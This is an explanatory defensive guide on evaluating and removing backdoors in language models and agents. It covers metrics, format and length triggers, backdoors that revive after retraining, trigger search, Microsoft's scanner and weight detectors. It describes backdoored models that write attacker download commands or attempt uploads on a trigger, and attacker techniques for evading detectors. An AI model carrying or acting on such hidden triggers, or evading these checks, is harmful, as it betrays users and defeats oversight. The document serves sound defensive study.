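The ASR often includes only answers that contain the exact payload. In one experiment, the payload was "I am sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting a direction associated with the backdoor from layer 20 of Llama-2-7B-Chat brought the ASR below 5 percent. But 69.5 percent of the answers to triggered prompts were "Sorry. I can not help with that", which didn't count because the first two words were missing.

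A better measure asks how many good answers the trigger still costs:

remaining effect = 1 − (share of good answers with the trigger) / (share expected from a model without the backdoor)

In the same experiment, editing the best layer produced good answers to 30 percent of triggered prompts, compared with an expected 66 percent. The remaining effect was 1 − 0.30/0.66, or about 54 percent. The choice of measure also changed which layer looked best. Editing layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers as editing layer 20, which had the lowest ASR.

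Some payloads have no fixed wording. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a model that, when the trigger is present, answers normally except for adding a fact about whales after the first sentence. A tester wouldn't think to search for whales, but a judge who sees pairs of answers, one with the trigger and one without, has a fair chance of noticing the whale facts.

For agents, the comparison should cover actions as well as text. Huang and colleagues scored each trigger against every payload in the experiment, not just its own, and so discovered that some triggers had come to activate a different payload. A user could log every deletion, payment, email and upload, and check whether any of these becomes more common when the trigger is present.

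### Testing in the real setting

A model that behaves well on standard questions can still behave badly when users need answers in a particular format. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat, and harmful answers almost disappeared from the standard test. But when the instructions asked for answers formatted as Python strings, which resembled the original training data, 0.41 percent of answers (about ten in 2,400) were still harmful. Most of these came from two of the eight test questions, so a smaller test could easily have missed the problem.

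The gap was much wider when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data instead of training on one after the other. With 20 percent insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4 percent of standard answers were harmful, compared with 22.3 percent of answers in the Python format. Nobody had planted a trigger in these models, but the Python format had accidentally become one.

Numerical precision can matter as much as format. In Fu and Gao's tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model responded to the exact trigger half the time at 16 bits and every time at 4 bits. R1 1776's censorship returned when Perplexity compressed the model. Tests should also include the longest inputs the model will receive, because a backdoor like Wen and colleagues' responds to length alone. They should include conversations with many turns too, because a trigger can consist of small strings scattered through the conversation,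 as in *You Are the Trigger*.

### How quickly a removed backdoor returns

If retraining has only suppressed a backdoor, the model should relearn it more easily than a model that never had it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They retrained models that several defences had cleaned, using five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. After two of the best defences, the attack success rate (ASR) climbed back to about 82 and 85 percent on average. Models that had never had a backdoor barely learned it from the same images.

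Cleaned models also resisted when the defender had known the real trigger and trained them on triggered images with correct labels. To see why, Min and colleagues blended each cleaned model with its backdoored original in varying proportions. Most cleaned models lay close to blends in which the backdoor worked, so a little training could restore it. Models trained on the real trigger lay much further from such blends.

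Newer experiments on other kinds of model give similar results. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that most defences for vision transformers, a newer type of image model, failed the same test. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, and found that 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high ASR after most defences.

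Fu and Gao provide a test on language models. They planted a backdoor in a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B that made it write a command to download and run an attacker's script. They then removed from each part of the adapter the direction that responded most to trigger-like text. The payload had appeared on 70.3 percent of 1,000 test prompts and now appeared on none. Next they merged the adapter into the model and trained on five poisoned examples:

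| Starting point | ASR after one pass | After two passes | After three passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model with the backdoor suppressed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Original base model, never poisoned | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Base model trained on 1,000 harmless instructions | 0% | 42% | 100% |

In the second row, five examples and two passes were enough to poison a clean model, so what remained of the old backdoor saved the attacker only one pass. Someone who can train the model on poisoned examples could plant a new backdoor anyway. The remnant matters more when the owner keeps training on public data that may contain a little of the original poison, because an amount too small to poison a clean model might still revive a suppressed backdoor.

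Anyone who knows the trigger can run this test on a disposable copy. The attack success rate after retraining means little unless it is compared with the rate for a similar model that never had the backdoor. Most of the figures in the table come from only 12 prompts, so a user should use more.

### What zero failures can establish

If n independent tests produce no failures, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is

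p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 tests, this is 0.3 percent. Fu and Gao use a slightly more cautious formula, which gives 0.38 percent for their 1,000 prompts.

The tests also have to be independent. Fu and Gao's prompts combined 50 instructions with 20 endings each. If an instruction that doesn't trigger the behaviour with one ending tends not to trigger it with the others, the test is closer to 50 independent trials than 1,000, and the upper bound rises to about 6 percent. New instructions therefore provide more evidence than new variations on old ones.

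Even if a model fails on 0.3 percent of triggered prompts, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

Above all, the bound applies only to inputs like those in the test, and ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger. Guessing triggers at random doesn't solve this because there are too many possibilities. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, three-word triggers. A million random guesses would cover less than a hundred-millionth of them, and trying them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 4,000 years.

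Fuzzy triggers make the search much shorter. If any one of the three words sets off the backdoor, testing 50,000 prompts will find it in under a minute at the same speed. If the backdoor needs two of them in order, there are 2.5 billion pairs to try, which takes about a month. But an attacker can train the model to ignore near misses, and finding the trigger then requires the full search, which is infeasible.

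A defender searching for a backdoor must also be able to recognise its payload. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained several hundred backdoored models with one billion to 70 billion parameters and assumed that the defender knew what the attacker wanted, such as compliance with harmful requests. They argue that the search is hopeless without this knowledge, because every model has countless harmless "triggers", such as the words "Respond Spanish:", that reliably change its output.

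The researchers had trouble finding the triggers even when they knew the payload. A scan of 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers often ranked the planted word highly, but many other words also made the models comply. A standard method that adjusts a prompt step by step to produce the payload found only these general weaknesses, never the planted trigger. Their best method, which measures how sharply each token disturbs the weights behind refusals, recovered 42 percent of triggers. Triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues reconstructed them in toy models but failed to do so in more realistic ones.

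### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, needs neither the trigger nor the payload. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. As Bullwinkel and colleagues explain, it works in four stages:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it write. Repeating this with 510 different sampling settings often brings out poisoned training examples, trigger included.
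2. Find strings that recur in the output.
3. Score pieces of those strings as possible triggers, and keep the ten best.
4. Add each of the ten to ordinary prompts and check whether the answers change drastically.

The score in the third stage combines three signals. When the trigger is real, its tokens receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, as if the model were processing them separately. The model's usual answer also becomes much less probable, and the output becomes more predictable. The scanner measures predictability by the entropy of the possible next tokens, −Σ p ln p, which is lower when the output is more predictable. For example, the entropy is 4.6 when 100 tokens are equally likely, and about 0.1 when one of them has a probability of 99 percent.

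Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Two of the models came from Hugging Face and the rest were their own. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models whose payload was a fixed sentence. It also found working triggers in five of the six that wrote insecure code, although one trigger looked nothing like the original. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

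Thirteen is a small sample, so by the formula above, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 21 percent. False alarms are less serious than misses, because the user can check an alarm by trying the suspected trigger that comes with it. If one model in 100 had a backdoor of the kind tested, and the scanner missed 12 percent of such backdoors, a clear scan would lower the probability of a backdoor from 1 percent to about 0.12 percent.

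A clear scan is much weaker evidence that other kinds of backdoor are absent. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and recommends it as one defence among several. All the test backdoors came from fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to poisoned pretraining text, where the poisoned examples are a tiny part of the training data. The leak that the scanner relies on was also nearly absent from a backdoor triggered by a topic and a tone, the Harry Potter backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*.

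Retraining might erase the poisoned examples from a model's memory before it removes the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test this, but the possibility is a good reason to scan the model before retraining as well as after. Any trigger found beforehand can go into both the training data and the tests.

### Detectors that examine the weights

Another approach looks for traces of tampering in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that does this without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, but an attacker who knew the method could train a model to evade it.

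A detector can also catch every attack and still be useless. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector called Watch the Weights on the agents whose backdoors had survived clean fine-tuning. The detector subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, finds the main directions of change, and records how strongly normal tasks activate them. It then raises an alarm for any task whose activations fall outside the normal range.

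The detector flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97 percent of harmless tool-use tasks and 100 percent of harmless web tasks, so its alarms on web tasks did not help distinguish attacks from harmless tasks. If 1 percent of tool-use tasks were attacks, an alarm would raise the probability that a task was an attack from 1 percent to 1.03 percent.

The researchers attribute the false alarms to the examples that defined "normal". For tool use, nearly all of the examples were general tool-calling conversations, so legitimate airline bookings looked abnormal to the detector. Users should therefore measure false alarms on their own tasks before relying on any detector, and should distrust a detection rate reported without a false-alarm rate.

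### Testing for a known bias

When testers know which questions to ask, as they usually do for bias, the main danger is testing on topics the model was just trained on. A model trained on answers about Tiananmen Square may do well on other questions about it but still evade questions about a lesser-known protest. It makes sense for a developer with a list of 300 sensitive topics to train on 200 and keep all questions about the other 100 for testing. Developers who adjust the training after each test gradually fit the model to the test too, so some topics should stay unused until the final test.

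Small changes of framing can also bring a problem back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model never gave a harmful answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The equivalent test for political bias is to ask each held-back question in every language the model will be used in, and to request a summary, a speech or a school lesson as well as a direct answer.

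Comparing rates takes large samples. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap CrowdStrike found, between 19 and 27.2 percent vulnerable code, a user needs about 410 programs with the Tibetan customer in the prompt and 410 without. Showing that retraining has closed the gap takes more, about 3,000 programs of each kind to estimate the remaining gap to within 2 percentage points. A test with 100 of each could easily find "no significant difference" even if the whole gap remained.

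### When to limit permissions instead

How much testing is enough depends on how much harm a failure could do. For a chatbot that drafts letters, it is reasonable to use the model after a clear scan, clean results on several hundred varied prompts and a working check on known biases. The model could still contain a backdoor that these tests missed.

A single failure may be too many for an agent that can move money or delete files. Showing that fewer than one triggered prompt in a million causes harm would take three million tests without a harmful result, and those tests would cover only a trigger the user already knows. Removing the agent's ability to do the damage works whatever the trigger is. Cohere's sandbox stopped Qwen's attempted upload even though no one had predicted the attempt.

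Blocking internet access helps, but Boisvert and colleagues point out that a backdoored agent could still delete data, change permissions, or email confidential material through an approved account. An agent that only needs to read a database shouldn't have permission to change it, and one that pays invoices could be restricted to known recipients, with a person approving anything unusual.

Limiting a model's permissions can't prevent harm that is in the text it writes. A model needs no special access to write insecure code or slanted summaries, so people or other tools have to check its output. For code, that means running the same security checks on the model's work as on a new employee's.
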